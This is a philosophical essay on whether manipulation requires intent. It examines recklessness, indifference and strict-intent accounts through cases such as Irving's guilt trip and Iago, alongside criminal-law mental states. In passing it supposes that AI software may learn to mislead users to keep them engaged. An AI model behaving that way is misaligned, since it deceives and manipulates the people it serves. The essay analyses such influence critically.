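# Does manipulation require intent? Recklessness in human and machine manipulators

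## What it means to ask whether manipulation requires intent

Manipulation is influence on what a person does, thinks or feels that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people usually find objectionable. Guilt trips, flattery and false urgency are familiar examples. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition, and in particular about what state of mind it requires. Some hold that a manipulator must intend to mislead or exploit the other person. Others think it is enough to want something from a person and be reckless about how one gets it, and a third group thinks the influencer's state of mind does not matter. The question now matters more in practice because companies run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, that influences users in ways that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately, and it is far from clear that the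 software intends anything.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya after good reasons have failed to move her. He might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, or make her feel guilty for preferring her own. To make the guilt trip concrete, suppose they are siblings, and Tonya is visiting their mother and plans to go home on Friday. Irving wants her to stay for the weekend, so he tells her that their mother will be heartbroken if she leaves. In fact, their mother has plans of her own and would hardly mind. Tonya feels guilty and stays.

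Now keep the words, the tone of voice, the guilt and the outcome fixed, and change only what is in Irving's mind:

- The calculating Irving knows that their mother will be fine. He wants Tonya to feel a guilt that he knows she has no reason to feel, because it will keep her there.
- The shrugging Irving suspects that he is exaggerating. He could ask their mother, but he doesn't bother, and he makes the remark anyway.
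- The unthinking Irving makes the remark because remarks like it have worked before. Whether it is true, or gives Tonya any reason to stay, never crosses his mind.
- The honest Irving believes that their mother will be heartbroken, and tells Tonya because he thinks she ought to take it into account.

All four want to get Tonya to stay, and all four use a remark that makes her feel guilty. Almost everyone would say that the calculating Irving manipulates his sister. People disagree about the others because they disagree about how much of the calculating Irving's state of mind a manipulator must share.

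### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines two people who want money from a woman named Valerie. Cody tells her to choose between her money and her life, which is coercion. Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need, which is rational persuasion. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes fund-raisers whose cause is worthy but who keep quiet about how much of the money pays for overhead, including generous salaries for people who do their job. If Valerie gave to them, she would be making up her own mind and under no threat, but they would have withheld a fact she needed to decide well.

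Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, find it unhelpful to define manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, partly because philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion well enough for this. The definition is also too broad. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to influence his companion without giving her anything to reason about, yet, as Todd observes, many people would be reluctant to call him a manipulator.

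Philosophers have therefore looked for a feature that manipulative influences share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of their proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The trickery account fits the fund-raisers, but it fits poorly with a teenager who nags for a new phone, who hides nothing and need not cause any false belief. The pressure account covers the nagging but not the fund-raisers, and it draws no sharp line between manipulation and coercion. A doctor who lets a patient see how upset she will be if he refuses a drug is pressuring him, and with enough pressure this becomes coercion.

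Whether Irving's remark works by trickery or by pressure, we still have to ask whether he must have meant it to work that way for the remark to count as manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk expect any conclusion about intention in manipulation to hold for coercion as well. If they are right, intention cannot be what distinguishes the two.

(Writers on free will also use the word "manipulation" for something more drastic, such as neuroscientists who steer a man's desires through a chip in his brain. The dispute about intent concerns the ordinary kind.)

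### Intention under a description

The question "Did Irving do it intentionally?" is incomplete until one specifies what "it" is. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this point in her book *Intention*, passages of which appear with a commentary in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*. In her example, a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, and making a squeaky noise with the saw. These all describe one action, and he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Anscombe's test is to ask him "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that calls for a reason. If he can honestly reply that he was not aware he was sawing Smith's plank, then he is sawing the plank intentionally but not sawing Smith's plank intentionally. Donald Davidson rejected much else in her account of action but accepted this point, as Hunter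 notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*.

Irving's remark can also be described as telling Tonya something about their mother, getting Tonya to stay, or making her feel guiltier than the facts warrant. Every version of Irving acts intentionally under the description "getting Tonya to stay", but only the calculating Irving intends the unwarranted guilt. If asked why he is making his sister feel guiltier than she should, the unthinking Irving may sincerely answer that he didn't know he was.

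Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that philosophers might have in mind when they tie manipulation to intention. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must have an intention with a particular content. Noggle, for instance, views manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, such as truth in the case of belief. All four Irvings meet the general requirement, so any disagreement about them concerns the specific one. It is doubtful whether a machine meets even the general requirement.

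Here, "intent to manipulate" means intending both the aim of an act and the feature that makes the act manipulative. A person can meet this specific requirement without having the word in mind. The calculating Irving may never think of what he does as "manipulating", and might be offended by the word, but he still intends his remark to produce guilt without grounds. If he also had to think of it as manipulation, people could escape the charge by thinking well of themselves.

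A person can also know that he is doing something without aiming to do it. Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into a house from a source that someone has poisoned. *Intention* (2009), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapts the case: a man pumps for wages, discovers that the water is poisoned, and carries on. He does not want or intend to harm the people in the house, but according to the entry he poisons them intentionally. So "intentionally" can cover results that someone merely foresees, while "intending" a result is narrower. Criminal lawyers have separate words for foreseeing a result and intending it.

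### Four mental states in criminal law

Lawyers call the mental element of an offence its *mens rea*, and philosophers who write about manipulation have borrowed some of their terms, above all "reckless" and "negligent". Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute, gives standard definitions. The Code's drafters wanted legislatures to replace older words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning according to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a note in an online casebook. Many legislatures did so at least in part. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five American states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

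The four states run from most to least culpable. In the example, a roofer throws an old slate off a roof and it injures a passer-by.

| Mental state | What it requires, where the element is a result | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | He dislikes the passer-by and throws the slate to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants the roof clear, but the pavement is packed and he knows the slate will hit somebody |
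| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result | He knows that people use the pavement, realises someone may be there, and throws without looking |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | It never occurs to him that there is a pavement below, though a careful roofer would have checked |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from the conduct expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation. The risk must also be unjustifiable. A firefighter who throws slates off a burning roof to reach a child may be neither reckless nor negligent, even if he puts the people below at the same risk as a careless roofer would. The difference between the two states is that a reckless person knows of the risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person hasn't noticed it. So someone who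 never considers what kind of influence he is having on others cannot be reckless about it in the Code's sense, even if he would have cared little had he considered it.

Several of the Code's rules bear on manipulation. Each element of an offence has its own mental state requirement, so a person can act with purpose as to one element and recklessly as to another. A higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a rule against reckless conduct also applies to people who act on purpose. If a statute specifies no mental state, the accused must have been at least reckless, not merely negligent. Unless the law provides otherwise, the accused need not know that his conduct is an offence, just as Irving need not know that his conduct is called "manipulation". The Code also allows other statutes to create offences that require no mental state at all.

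In Irving's case, the two elements are Tonya's staying and her unwarranted guilt. All four versions of Irving act with the purpose of getting her to stay. As to the guilt, the calculating Irving acts with purpose, the shrugging Irving is reckless, and the unthinking Irving is at most negligent. The honest Irving is negligent if he should have known their mother better, and otherwise not at fault. The legal categories fit only roughly, since nobody would call a remark about a weekend visit a gross departure from acceptable conduct, and a philosopher who writes "reckless" or "negligent" may not use the words exactly as the statute defines them.

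### Manipulation, wrongness and blame

Whether an influence is manipulation, whether it is wrong, and whether the person behind it is to blame are three separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first the identification question and the second the evaluation question. In its example, an FBI interrogator seems clearly to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, but he also seems justified. Most philosophers therefore avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, since that definition would make justified manipulation a contradiction. They disagree about how strong the presumption against manipulation is. Some think that it always counts against an act, even when saving lives outweighs it. Others think that in some cases, such as misdirection in a game, it does not count against the act at all, and Shlomo Cohen denies that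 manipulation is even typically bad.

Todd suggests that a person who attempts to manipulate someone needs an excuse or a justification. In the usual sense, a justification shows that the act was not wrong, as with the interrogator, while an excuse reduces or removes the blame for a wrong act. Childhood is a plausible excuse, and certain personality disorders may be another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that both may make a person less blameworthy for manipulative behaviour, but that it is counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children or people with such disorders cannot behave manipulatively.

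A person can also wrong someone, and be to blame for it, without manipulating them. Cody's threat is the obvious example. Todd adapts a subtler one from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, perhaps because he earns a dollar for every car that arrives there. He deceives them for money, but Todd doubts that he manipulates them.

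A manipulator's state of mind could affect whether he manipulates at all, or only how much he is to blame. One could say that the unthinking Irving manipulates Tonya just as the calculating one does, but deserves less blame. Or one could say that he does not manipulate her, and that his fault is careless talk. The criminal law's ranking of mental states cannot settle which view is right, because it measures only culpability. The slate injures the passer-by whatever the roofer was thinking, and his thoughts determine only what he is guilty of. But a person who believes what he says is not lying, even if what he says is false. Much of the dispute about intent is over whether manipulating someone is more like injuring them or more like lying to them.

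### Four answers

On the strict-intent view, manipulation, like lying, requires an intent to do it, so only the calculating Irving manipulates. On the aim-plus-recklessness view, which the philosopher Marcia Baron defends, people manipulate if they aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about the means. That includes the shrugging Irving, and perhaps the unthinking one, depending on how strictly one takes "reckless". On Michael Klenk's carelessness view, people manipulate when they do not choose a means of influence for its power to show the other person reasons, so the unthinking Irving is plainly a manipulator and the honest one is not. On the influence-centred view, manipulation depends on the kind of influence exerted, whatever the influencer's state of mind. If producing unwarranted guilt is influence of that kind, even the honest Irving manipulates his sister.

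## A person who wants something and does not care how they get it: Baron's argument

Suppose Dana wants to borrow her flatmate Eve's car for the weekend. She tells Eve that Eve is the most generous person she knows, that their other friends lend each other their cars all the time, and that without a car she will miss her grandmother's birthday. Dana has no idea whether their friends do this, and she could take the train to her grandmother's. But she hasn't planned to mislead Eve or make her feel mean. She says whatever might get her the car, and she would have given a good reason if one had come to mind first.

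In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone without intending to mislead or exploit them. It is enough to have both "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants" and "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dana never intended to mislead or exploit anyone, but on Baron's account this is not a defence, because she is trying to get the car and knows that she is making things up as she goes along.

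Baron's title borrows the legal term *mens rea*. In the language of the *Model Penal Code*, her manipulator acts purposely with regard to what the other person will do and recklessly with regard to the means. Recklessness is only the minimum. Gerald K. Harrison (2015), in his review of the collection containing the chapter, reports that for Baron it is enough to be "reckless (or worse)", so the calculating Irving is a manipulator too.

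Baron does not drop intent altogether. Allen Wood, another contributor to the collection, defines coercion and manipulation by what happens to the victim's freedom, and accepts that there can be coercion without a coercer and manipulation without a manipulator. Baron replies that "force" is the more natural word for coercion without a coercer. In Harrison's example, a barking dog can force someone to cross the road, but a person who threatens her may also wrong her, apparently because he coerces her. Harrison thinks the same goes for manipulation. If sunny weather had put Eve in a generous mood, it would have influenced her decision about the car, but nobody would have manipulated her.

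The case for treating recklessness about the means as enough for manipulation is clearest from Eve's side. Suppose she finds out about the train and complains. "I wasn't trying to mislead you" is a poor answer, even if it is true, because Dana was trying to get the car and didn't care whether she misled Eve along the way. A strict-intent theorist can agree that Dana behaved badly while calling it something other than manipulation. That view classifies two people differently even when they say the same things for the same purpose, with the same effect, because one has thought about her methods and the other hasn't bothered to.

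Baron's approach may also explain what very different manipulative tactics have in common. Liam Patrick Moore (2016), in another review of the collection, says she counts lies, false promises and browbeating as manipulation, along with acting on the target's circumstances or the people around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Baron's work offers a way to cover both trickery, such as false promises, and pressure, such as browbeating, by looking for the common feature in the manipulator instead of in the influence. The liar and the browbeater both want something from another person and take too little care over how they get it.

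### What a manipulator need not intend, and what she need not know

Harrison sums up Baron's view by saying that the manipulator's intention need not be conscious and need not be an intention to manipulate. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

The claim that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate is about the content of her intention, and it can be read in two ways. It might mean only that she need not think of what she is doing as "manipulation", which hardly anyone disputes. Baron needs the stronger claim that a manipulator need not intend what makes her means manipulative. Strict-intent theorists reject this stronger claim. According to Harrison, the intention can simply be to influence. Dana, for example, intends to get the car but does not intend Eve to believe anything false.

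According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron holds that a manipulator need not be aware that she aims to get the other person to do what she wants. This is a claim about self-knowledge, and a strict-intent theorist could accept it. He would say that manipulation requires an intention to mislead or exploit, but that people can hide such intentions from themselves.

Baron's awareness claim fits badly with Anscombe's test, by which a sincere "I wasn't aware I was doing that" shows that the act was not intentional under that description. To allow for aims that people don't know they have, Baron needs other evidence of an aim, most obviously the pattern of a person's behaviour. Suppose Ruth's daughter Nell is deciding whether to take a job abroad. On the phone, Ruth talks about her long, empty evenings, although she sees friends on most of them. She brings them up only when Nell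 mentions the job, and she drops the subject as soon as Nell sounds doubtful about going. A listener could reasonably conclude that Ruth is trying to keep her daughter at home, even if Ruth sincerely believes she is just chatting about her week.

Ruth may or may not be aware of her aim, and she may or may not be aware of the risk that her talk will give Nell a false impression and make her feel guilt that the facts don't support. The four combinations lead to different results if we use the criminal law's definition of "reckless".

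| Ruth's state of mind | Aware of her aim? | Aware of the risk? | Reckless in the criminal law's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants Nell to stay, and realises she may be painting too bleak a picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She wants Nell to stay, but it never occurs to her that she is exaggerating | Yes | No | No, at most negligent |
| She thinks she is only chatting, but sees that Nell is taking it harder than she should, and carries on | No | Yes | Yes |
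| She thinks she is only chatting, and notices nothing | No | No | No, at most negligent |

The third row shows that Baron can allow unconscious aims and still use "reckless" exactly as lawyers do, without contradicting herself. Recklessness in the *Model Penal Code* is about the risk that an act creates, and Ruth can see that risk without admitting to herself why she is running it. She can therefore be reckless in pursuing an aim she doesn't know she has. The difficulty comes in the second and fourth rows, where Ruth doesn't notice the risk. Much ordinary guilt-tripping is probably like this. If Baron means "reckless" strictly, people who guilt-trip others without noticing the risk do not manipulate them, however practised they are at getting their way.

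### Recklessness without awareness

Baron has also written about criminal law, including the difference between subjective standards, which depend on what the accused was thinking, and objective ones, which depend on what a reasonable person would have thought. She therefore probably knew when she chose the word "reckless" that lawyers usually require awareness of the risk. But she writes of recklessness *in the way* a person pursues a goal, which is closer to ordinary usage. People call a driver reckless because of how he drives, often without asking whether he thought about the danger to pedestrians.

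Legislators and judges have had to deal with people who take serious risks without being aware of them, mostly because those people were drunk. Suppose the roofer who throws slates off a roof has spent his lunch hour in the pub. He throws one without thinking of the pavement below, which he would have remembered if he were sober. By the ordinary definition he is only negligent. But the *Model Penal Code* makes an exception for people who get themselves drunk. If recklessness is enough for an offence, it is no defence that they failed to notice a risk they would have noticed sober.

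One defence of this rule is that the roofer did knowingly take a risk, but earlier, when he ordered his drinks. Critics answer that getting drunk is not the same as disregarding a danger to a passer-by, and that many people who get drunk have no reason to expect that they will endanger anyone. Some manipulators' fault can also be traced to an earlier choice. A salesman might learn in his first week that customers often misunderstand the finance terms in his script, decide not to worry about it, and a year later recite the script without thinking. He was consciously reckless once, and that may be enough to call him reckless now. But Ruth in the fourth row may have picked up her way of talking from her mother without ever making such a decision.

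For a time, English judges applied a looser test to everyone. In 1981 the House of Lords heard the case of Caldwell, who had a grudge against a hotel's owner, got drunk and set fire to the hotel while guests were inside. He said it had not crossed his mind that anyone might be in danger. Lord Diplock held that a person is reckless if he creates an obvious risk and gives no thought to it. By this standard the unthinking Irving is reckless, and so is Ruth in all four rows, if a reasonable person would have found the risk obvious. The Lords abandoned the test in 2003, in the case of two boys, aged eleven and twelve, who had lit some newspapers behind a shop. The boys expected the fire to burn itself out on the concrete, but it spread to the building. Under Diplock's test they were as reckless as Caldwell, because it did not matter whether they were capable of seeing a risk that an adult would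 have seen.

The boys' case shows that thoughtlessness can have different causes. People may fail to notice a risk because they are young, tired, nervous or badly informed, or because they don't care about the people it falls on. The legal philosopher Antony Duff has argued that recklessness is fundamentally practical indifference, and that a person's failure to notice something can reveal how little it matters to him. If Ruth would stop at once on learning that she had made Nell feel guilty over nothing, her failure to notice is an ordinary lapse. But if she would carry on anyway, her attitude to Nell is much like that of someone who knowingly takes the risk, and the main difference is that she didn't think of it.

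Duff's account lets Baron call some people reckless even though they are unaware of the risk, without calling every thoughtless person reckless. It also distinguishes two versions of the unthinking Irving whom the Code would treat alike. Neither considered the risk, but one would be mortified to learn that their mother had plans of her own and that Tonya had stayed for nothing, while the other would be pleased that it had worked. Only the second is indifferent to the risk.

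### Insufficient concern for the other as an agent

Indifference is also closer to Baron's second statement of her view, in which a manipulator combines the aim with too little concern for the other person as an agent. Concern for someone as an agent means caring whether she gets to make up her own mind based on reasons she can assess, which is different from caring whether she is well or happy. A son who frightens his father into moving to a care home may be devoted to him and deeply concerned for his health, but still have too little concern for him as an agent.

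If "reckless" has its legal meaning, the recklessness formula and the concern formula are not equivalent. Anyone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk of misleading another person has given too little weight to that person's judgment, at least on that occasion, even if he worries about it afterwards. So whoever satisfies the recklessness formula will normally satisfy the concern formula too. But people can show insufficient concern without noticing any risk, as the indifferent Irving does, and he satisfies only the concern formula. Most of this difference disappears if "reckless" is used in Duff's sense.

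The concern formula still has a gap. Suppose a financial adviser who despises her clients wants one of them to move his savings into a safer fund, and doesn't care whether he understands why. She gives him a clear and accurate explanation anyway, because in her experience that gets clients out of her office fastest. She has the aim and lacks concern for him as an agent, but it would be strange to say that she manipulates him, because there is nothing reckless in the way she pursues her goal. To get this case right, the formula would also have to require that the lack of concern show in the choice of means.

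The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering good arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want to hear them. He too shows little respect for her as an agent, and this time the disrespect shows in his method. But he is a pest, not a manipulator. The encyclopedia uses the example against an earlier account of Baron's, but it works at least as well against the concern formula. A mugger also has an aim and very little concern for his victim as an agent, but he uses coercion, not manipulation.

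A definition of manipulation that relies on recklessness must specify what the manipulator is reckless about. To avoid circularity, it must describe this without using the concept of manipulation, for example as the risk of causing a false belief, unwarranted guilt, or pressure unrelated to the merits of the choice. Moti Gorin, who also contributed to the collection, offers one candidate. According to Harrison, Gorin holds that manipulators either use means of influence that do not track reasons, or steer people towards things that the manipulators themselves do not believe the reasons support. In rational persuasion, the persuader's motives, the method and the other person's thinking all connect to the same reasons.

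Whichever candidate one prefers, the bad feature presumably has to be present, not just risked. Suppose that the Irving who shrugs and never checks with his mother turns out to be right that she would have been heartbroken. He was reckless, but he told his sister something true that she would want to take into account, so it is more natural to say that he could easily have manipulated her than that he did. Similarly, a roofer who throws a slate without looking and hits nobody has been reckless but has not injured anyone. Baron's title suggests that she is describing only the mental element of manipulation. If so, her account is compatible with the cases of the unwelcome arguer and the mugger, but it needs to be combined with an account of the kind of influence involved.

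Baron's account is also incomplete because it leaves open whether insufficient concern includes a concern that someone is incapable of having. A four-year-old who has learned that sobbing gets him a second ice cream has an aim, but he shows no concern for his mother as an agent because he doesn't yet have the idea of one. If insufficient concern includes a concern he is incapable of having, he can manipulate her, as most parents would agree. If it includes only a concern that he could have had, he can't. A company's software is in some respects like the boy, since it may adjust what it shows users to keep them on a website and has no concern for them at all. On the first reading, the software could be a manipulator, though one would still have to show that it has an aim. The second reading rules this out. The people who build the software are a simpler case, because a manager who wants users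 to stay longer, reads a warning that the system may be learning to mislead them, and releases it anyway is reckless in the ordinary legal sense.

### Clumsy suitors and eager salespeople

A critic may object that if wanting something from others without examining one's methods is enough for manipulation, then much of courtship, commerce and family life is manipulative. A nervous man on a first date might overdo the compliments, laugh too hard at his companion's jokes and exaggerate his love of hiking. A woman selling mattresses might believe that hers are the best in town and tell every customer that a new one will change their life. Both have an aim, but neither has thought about whether their methods help the other person decide well.

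One could accept this conclusion. Shlomo Cohen counts many of the ways people smooth over awkwardness and insecurity as manipulation, and he sees nothing typically wrong with it. But Baron can't accept the conclusion as easily, because she holds that there is a moral presumption against manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a presumption becomes less plausible the more innocent conduct counts as manipulation. If every eager compliment on a date were manipulation, it would be odd to think that each one needed a defence.

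Baron can do better by insisting that recklessness requires a substantial risk, as it does in criminal law, and not just a failure to think about one's methods. The man on the date runs no great risk of misleading his companion, because she knows that people are on their best behaviour on first dates and discounts what he says, as customers discount some of a mattress seller's enthusiasm. The risk is real only where the other person is likely to rely on something she can't easily check or discount. Examples would be the man saying he is single when he isn't sure his marriage is over, or the saleswoman assuring a customer with a bad back that the mattress will cure it.

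This reply seems to partly undermine the looser sense of "reckless". Baron needs a loose sense to include the habitual guilt-tripper and a demanding one to exclude the nervous suitor, though neither notices what they are doing. Indifference can still distinguish them, because it shows in how people respond once they do notice. The suitor who sees that his companion is uncomfortable will probably be embarrassed and stop. If the saleswoman realises that a customer has misunderstood the guarantee, she can explain it again or let the misunderstanding stand and write up the order. If she would let it stand, she was already indifferent to whether the customer understood, not merely eager to make the sale.

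The test can be hard to apply because it depends on what people would do in situations that may never arise. Eve might have to live with Dana for months before she knew whether Dana's chatter was careless or indifferent. Accounts that require intent have a similar problem. Moore notes that if manipulation depends on an intent to mislead, it is hard to be sure that anyone is a manipulator, because intentions are private and others have to guess at them. Indifference may be somewhat easier to establish than a plan to mislead, because one can tell people what effect they are having and watch what they do next.

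The reply also counts some eager salespeople as manipulators, and Baron has no reason to regret that. A man who sells extended warranties by telling every customer that repairs cost a fortune, without any idea what they cost, is doing what Dana does to Eve, even if he is cheerful and sincerely wants to make the sale.

### Manipulativeness as a vice

Baron took up the mental element of manipulation in *Manipulativeness* (2003), while explaining what is wrong with being a manipulative person, as opposed to what manipulation is. She used Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two opposite vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her proposal, people can go wrong in how much they try to influence what others do, and also in whom they try to influence, how, when and for what ends. Manipulative people err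 on the side of excess, while people at the opposite extreme keep useful advice to themselves or do nothing to stop a drunk guest from driving home.

That opposite vice bears on the overbreadth objection. Baron thinks that a good person sometimes ought to steer others and that a person who never does so also has a fault, so she does not regard influence as suspect in itself. A suitor so worried about manipulating his date that he never lets her know he likes her would not be a model of respect.

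Her starting point also helps explain why she would not require awareness. People seldom know their own vices. A stingy man may think he is careful with money, but he is still stingy, because his stinginess consists in what he attends to and what he fails to consider. If manipulativeness is a similar vice, it would be surprising if having it required consciously disregarding a risk. This supports reading "recklessness" in the 2014 chapter as indifference, though it doesn't prove that Baron meant it that way. The trait is still distinct from the act, as Moore stresses in his account of her view. Someone who is normally scrupulous may manipulate a friend once, during a bad week.

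According to the encyclopedia, the vice may not work as a definition of manipulation, because coercion and unwelcome arguments are also excesses in how one influences others. Baron was explaining a trait, so she may not have intended her proposal as a definition. But the objection still means that the 2003 paper can't supply the account of bad means that the 2014 chapter needs.

### When reckless manipulation is wrong

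According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron's 2014 chapter defends the view that manipulation is presumed to be wrong, but that this presumption can be *defeated* or *outweighed*. When it is defeated, as with a feint in football, nothing counts against the act. When it is outweighed, the presumption stands but something else matters more. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well be right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would have been better, and he should have used one if it was available.

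Moore gives a different account, in which the moral status of a manipulative act depends on its end. This is hard to reconcile with the encyclopedia's account, which cites the relevant pages of the chapter. If only the end mattered, Irving's good purpose would make his act acceptable, and he would have no reason to prefer an honest method that worked equally well.

This moral view fits awkwardly with the legal sense of recklessness, because a person can be reckless about a risk only if it is *unjustifiable*. If the FBI interrogator deliberately deceives the terrorist with the hidden bomb, he manipulates her and is justified. Now suppose he says whatever comes into his head, with no idea whether it is true, because the bomb will go off within the hour. The risk of misleading her is plainly worth taking, so he isn't reckless, and on Baron's first formula he doesn't manipulate her. It would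 be strange if he manipulated her only in the first case, since in both he uses similar words for the same purpose and with the same justification.

The concern formula has the same problem if "insufficient" means less concern than the terrorist is owed in the circumstances, since she may not be owed much when a bomb is about to explode. Either way, the definition of manipulation now includes a judgment about what is justified. Wood argues that philosophers should keep such judgments out of words like "manipulation", and should use these words to pick out facts that can then serve as reasons for condemning or approving an act. Baron could avoid the problem by measuring recklessness and concern against what people ordinarily owe one another, and asking about justification separately. The careless interrogator would then manipulate the terrorist just as the deceitful one does, and both would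 be right to do so.

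## Iago and the sincere persuader: the case for requiring intent to manipulate

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces his general, Othello, that Othello's wife Desdemona is having an affair with an officer named Cassio. Iago knows there is no affair. He drops hints, asks leading questions and plants Desdemona's handkerchief where Cassio will find it, and Othello becomes so jealous that he murders her.

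We can add to the play a loyal officer, Luca, who sees Cassio with the handkerchief and has no idea how he got it. Luca concludes that the affair is real, thinks Othello ought to know, and tells him in the same words Iago would have used. Othello becomes just as jealous, with the same result.

On the strict-intent view, Iago manipulates Othello and Luca does not. Gorin (2014) says in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that if any view of manipulation is dominant among philosophers, it is one of this kind, on which people manipulate only if they intentionally bypass or subvert someone's rational capacities.

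Comparing Iago with Luca gives a good argument against the influence-centred view, since both exert the same influence on Othello. But the comparison can't settle the dispute with Baron, who could also say that Luca doesn't manipulate Othello, provided Luca had decent grounds for his suspicion. To refute Baron, a strict-intent theorist needs an argument that also shows Dana didn't manipulate her flatmate Eve. Dana wanted to borrow Eve's car for the weekend and said whatever might persuade her, including that their friends lend each other their cars, with no idea whether they do.

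### What the manipulator must intend

Noggle pictures the manipulator as working three psychological levers in his victim, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match her view of what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting, as Iago does with Othello's beliefs and emotions.

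The intention need not involve deception. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. He is playing on her sympathy so that she will give his wishes more weight than he thinks they deserve this evening. Gretel already knows what he wants, and he isn't trying to change her mind about any fact.

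People disagree about what is relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle has to decide whose ideals count. He considers objective standards, the target's standards and the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. If Hansel sincerely believed his wishes should come first, his sulking might be selfish, but on this account it would not be manipulative.

Other authors describe the required intention differently. For Claudia Mills (1995), quoted in Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Massimo Renzo's (2025) view that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver extend the idea to pressure, describing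 a manipulator who has given up trying to convince the other person in good faith and deliberately exploits what he takes to be weak points in her motivation. Radim Bělohrad requires that the manipulator's real intentions differ from the ones he displays, which is true of Iago but not of a teenager who openly nags for a phone.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Because this definition concerns what the target can notice, it becomes a strict-intent view only if one adds that the influencer must mean to keep the influence hidden.

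The accounts that require a bad intention all clear Luca, but someone who believes in his own cause can still count as a manipulator under them. Suppose another officer, Marco, is also convinced of the affair because of gossip he trusts. He saw Desdemona drop the handkerchief and Cassio pick it up, so he knows it proves nothing. He shows it to Othello as proof anyway, because Othello will find it more convincing than gossip. Marco is sincere about his conclusion but not about the reason he gives for it. In Mills's terms, he offers a reason he knows to be bad, and in Noggle's, he draws Othello's attention to something irrelevant. He also fails a condition that the political theorist Keith Dowding sets for honest persuasion, that persuaders should offer the reasons that persuaded them.

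Noggle, one of the clearest defenders of the strict-intent view, appears to have become much less sure of it, though his arguments from 1996 still deserve an answer. In 2020 he still defined manipulation as an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state. According to the encyclopedia's summary, his 2025 book treats manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake, and counts giving in to pressure against one's better judgment as a mistake. This definition doesn't mention an attempt, so it does not by itself exclude mistakes that nobody meant to induce. Noggle also wrote the encyclopedia entry, and in its 2026 revision he says that Baron and the philosopher Kate Manne offer "compelling reasons" to think that requiring an intention to lead the target astray is too strict.

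### The parallel with lying

Noggle argues that manipulation, like lying, depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true. A woman who tells her employer she is ill when she believes she is well has lied, even if she turns out to have a fever. Similarly, Iago would have acted manipulatively even if, unknown to him, Desdemona really had been unfaithful. A man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, and Noggle thinks it makes no more sense to accuse a sincere person of manipulation. Because he regards lying as one form of manipulation, he thinks symmetry favours treating the other forms the same way.

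Shlomo Cohen denies that every lie is manipulative. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) gives the example of Smith, who is in a foul mood when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but says he has no clue, because he wants to avoid a follow-up question. Cohen thinks Smith lies without manipulating anyone, because Smith takes no interest in how the passer-by's mind works and doesn't try to control him. If Cohen is right, the argument from symmetry is reduced to an analogy. However, the example shows only that intending to mislead someone is not enough for manipulation, not that people can manipulate without that intention.

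The analogy with lying also depends on whether manipulating is more like lying or misleading. Luca misleads Othello without lying to him, and if "manipulate" works more like "mislead", a sincere person can manipulate. Noggle avoids this difficulty by taking "acting manipulatively" as the basic notion and setting "being manipulated" aside. That is reasonable for judging the influencer, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether she was manipulated.

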